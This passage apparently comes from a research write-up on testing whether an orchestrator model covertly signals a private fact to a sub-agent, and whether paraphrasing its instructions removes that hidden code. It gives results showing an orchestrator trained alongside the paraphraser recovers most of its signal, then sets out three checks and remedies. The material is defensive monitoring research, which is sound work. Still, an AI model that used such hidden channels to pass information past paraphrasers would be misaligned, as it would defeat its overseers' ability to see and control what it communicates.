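| Only after training | 64% | 67% | 3 points |
| During and after training | 65% | 74% | 9 points |

The twin's column shows that rewriting lowers performance on legitimate work by 5 or 6 points here. The last column gives the value of the private fact. Rewriting after training seems to remove three quarters of that value, but an orchestrator that trains with the paraphraser recovers most of it. A developer who ran only the test in the second row would greatly overestimate how much protection rewriting provides.

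These comparisons take a lot of data. With 400 jobs in each cell, the margin of error on the difference between two leads is about 9 points, and with 1,600 it is about 4.5. Using the same jobs throughout should reduce the margin somewhat. Each kind of orchestrator also needs several training runs. The lead includes the effect of any open mention of the fact in the orchestrator's instructions, so someone has to read them to find out how much of the lead comes from hidden signaling.

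When the lead disappears, the developer still needs to know whether the code is gone or has only become harder for this sub-agent to read. Three further checks help to tell these apart:

1. Train a classifier to predict the private fact from the rewritten instructions, and test it on new ones. If it beats guessing, information is still getting through, even if the sub-agent isn't using it. An accuracy well below guessing from the sub-agent itself is also a sign of surviving information.

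2. Give the sub-agent more help. It can have longer to think, or a history of rewritten instructions with their outcomes. In Dineen and colleagues' games, the receiver could read the rewritten messages only because it had such a history, so a test on a fresh copy would have found almost nothing.

3. Try other receivers, including any model that might replace the sub-agent. A larger one may be able to read what the current one can't, and the orchestrator's habits will still be there when the developer makes the switch.

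If all three fail, the paraphraser has probably removed the code for that fact. If the classifier succeeds and the receivers fail, the messages still leak the fact but the receivers aren't using it yet, so the developer should repeat the checks whenever the sub-agent, its memory or the paraphraser changes. If a receiver succeeds, the developer needs to find out what the rewriting preserved. A more aggressive paraphraser may remove a code in the wording, but it will also make the messages less accurate. If the code is in the tone or the choice of facts, the developer has to take those choices away from the orchestrator, for example by having a model that doesn't know the private fact write the instruction from a fixed list of job details.
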